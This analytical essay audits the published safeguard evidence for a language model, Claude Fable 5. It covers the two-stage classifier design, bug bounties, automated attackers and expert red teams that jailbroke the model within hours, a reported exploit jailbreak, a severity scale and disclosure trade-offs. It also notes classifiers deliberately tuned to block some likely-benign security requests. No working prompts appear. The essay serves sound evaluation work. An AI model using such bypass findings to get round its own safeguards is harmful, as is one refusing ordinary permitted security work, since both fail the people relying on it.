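| What to state | Details that prevent a misreading | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Property tested | Whether the disturbances were typical processing or malicious behaviour | European Commission |
| Adversary's knowledge and access | The threat actors and assumptions, and whether testers had the same information and tools as real attackers | AI Security Institute; Clymer and colleagues |
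| Outputs collected | How many items one key marked, and whether the adversary also had messages or originals | Cayre and colleagues |
| Number of tries | How many tries each test case allowed, and how many successes counted as a break | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Effort | Time spent by each tester, with their skills and incentives | Clymer and colleagues |
| Success criterion | The specification, and how the judge scored answers | Wang and colleagues; Clymer and colleagues |
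| False-alarm rate | Errors on varied content that the developer did not use in training | European Commission |
| What the testers did not try | Illegal strategies, safeguards tested separately, and differences from the deployed system | Clymer and colleagues |

For a watermark, the third row needs more than "200 images", because a test that draws a new key for every image does not measure key leakage. The last row is the easiest to leave out because it lists work the evaluators did not do.

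### Auditing the safeguards of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a language model released that June, claims that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic has since released newer versions, but this card gives enough detail for an outsider to check the claim. Anthropic also expects, more specifically, that the safeguards will withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

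The safeguards work in two stages. A probe examines the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. When a conversation is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over on most interfaces. The design has no secret key, so none of the published figures is evidence of key security.

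| Published result | Evidence of | Strongest conclusion it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of a hacking benchmark, after 27 turns on average | Robustness | They recognise nearly all of these tasks when nobody disguises them |
| An unnamed partner got no harmful answers to single requests, with or without 30 public jailbreaks | Robustness | They stopped these jailbreaks on the requests tested |
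| A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours, with two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one | Adversarial robustness of a similar system | Participants with this limited access could break simple tasks, but did not find a universal jailbreak |
| A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and no successes | Adversarial robustness | A small, brief effort by vetted testers failed |
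| An automated attacker completed 5 percent of short tasks, against 57 percent for Opus 4.8 | Adversarial robustness | This attacker did much worse against the new safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs achieved a Firefox exploit, after five days adapting an earlier jailbreak | Adversarial robustness, apparently of a similar system | Skilled testers could get a demanding task through |
| 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success | Adversarial robustness, though with established techniques | Those techniques did not work in 20 hours |
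| The UK AI Security Institute got single answers within hours, and some multi-step work after about two more days | Adversarial robustness | Expert testers could partly bypass the launch safeguards in under a week |

The partner that used the 30 public jailbreaks and the UK institute both tried to get single answers about cyberattacks from the final launch version. The partner's success rate was zero, while the institute's experts had a working jailbreak within hours. Someone who read only the partner's result could easily have mistaken a robustness figure for a security figure.

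The 410 benchmark runs cover only 41 software flaws, so they carry less information than 410 independent trials. If the safeguards step in after 27 turns on average, an attacker may already have received useful help by then.

The public bounty has the largest numbers, but they are weaker evidence than their size suggests. A thousand hours divided by 100,000 attempts is 36 seconds per attempt, so many attempts were probably quick variations on each other. The usual upper limit for repeated trials doesn't apply, because the attempts were not independent draws from the attacks a future adversary might use. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. They couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic states all of these limitations in the card. It doesn't say how the hours were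 divided, which matters because a thousand people spending an hour each would be a much weaker test than a few experts spending weeks.

The automated attacker could go back after a block and split a task into small pieces. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, which makes it more likely that failures came from the safeguards rather than from a lack of ability. But the company had trained the classifiers on attacks from its internal automated red-teamers. If the attacker in this test used similar methods, the 5 percent figure may understate how well an unfamiliar attacker would do. In a comment reported by SC Media, Anthropic gave a caveat in the other direction, saying that the tasks were mostly simple and that it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks of more complex and realistic tasks on its production system.

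Whether the safeguards withstood "several days" of testing depends on what counts as breaking them. If one harmful answer is enough, they failed within hours. If the attacker has to complete long tasks reliably, they held for the two or three days that the UK institute had spent by then. The institute warned that its results were interim and that the time its testers took does not measure how the safeguards compare with others.

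The section on robustness gives no false-alarm rate for the cyber classifiers. Elsewhere the card reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent of harmless requests through the API, but those requests cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, and the rate does not measure how often the classifiers block ordinary security work. According to SecurityWeek, early data showed that the safeguards switched at most 5 percent of sessions to the older model, but not how many of those switches were mistakes. Anthropic later said it had deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were likely benign, and had made this "safety margin" much larger than in earlier launches.

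The results support a narrower claim than "extremely difficult". One automated attacker was far less successful against the new safeguards than against the previous ones, and no tester reported a universal jailbreak in the time available. Experts could still get some harmful answers within hours and some harmful actions within days. The results don't establish how long a determined group would need to find a universal jailbreak. An outsider also couldn't use them in the safety-case model, which needs each tester's progress over time rather than totals.

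Press coverage can omit these qualifications. SecurityWeek described a bounty "spanning over 1,000 hours", but Anthropic had estimated the total to be on the order of 1,000 hours. SecurityWeek also wrote that outside red-teaming had found no critical bypasses, "underscoring the robustness of the safeguards".

### When a reported jailbreak has no agreed severity

Soon after the launch, Amazon reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the report prompted a US export control directive. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had to disable the model for all customers to comply. It later argued that the technique had exposed no unique capabilities, and brought the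 model back with an improved classifier.

The episode is consistent with the original claim, since Anthropic had said that a jailbreak was possible, but it shows the problem with having no agreed criterion for a serious failure. After the model's return, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block, including exploit development and the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find is in a lower-risk category, which the classifiers often allow. A list like this is most useful if it is written before testing begins, as in the first of the UK institute's steps. If a developer writes it after a break, readers may suspect that the criteria were chosen to exclude that break.

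The same post proposes a draft severity scale from 0 to 4. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 overall. Finding the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone had published it, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

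In the system card for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". "Critical" is the top level of the draft scale, so if the card uses that scale, the statement does not rule out jailbreaks at any lower level.

### How much to disclose

The audit was possible only because Anthropic published unflattering details, such as the UK institute's quick success and the use of a substitute model in the bounty. Without these details, readers would have had little reason to doubt the large totals. Customers and regulators also need this information to compare products.

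A full report can also help attackers by revealing which kinds of attack nobody has tried or which tasks the safeguards handle worst. The greatest danger is including a working jailbreak that others can copy. Anthropic's draft scale reflects this in its score for how easily attackers can obtain a technique, which is highest for public techniques and 0 for those a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity even if the model hasn't changed.

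The usual argument for disclosing computer security flaws is that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about them. This is convincing when the flaws can be fixed quickly. Anthropic acknowledges that some jailbreaks may have no near-term fix, and publishing those immediately could do more harm than good.

However, much of what an outside checker needs would give an attacker little practical help, including the number of testers, their hours and access, the success criterion and the false-alarm rate. Kerckhoffs's principle also suggests that publishing a general description of the design should do limited damage, provided the developer has tested the safeguards against people who knew it. Clymer and colleagues say that if the company plans to describe its safeguards publicly at launch, a fair test requires giving the red team that description beforehand.

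The UK institute recommends sharing the full justification with relevant third parties and possibly publishing a redacted version. Under the EU code, regulators can similarly request compliance documents and access to the marking and detection systems, while the law protects trade secrets. The drawback of confidential review is that the public must trust a reviewer whose evidence it can't see. A redacted report can reduce this drawback if it states what kind of information is missing and who has checked it. Removing a working prompt is much easier to justify than removing the number of hours or the success criterion.
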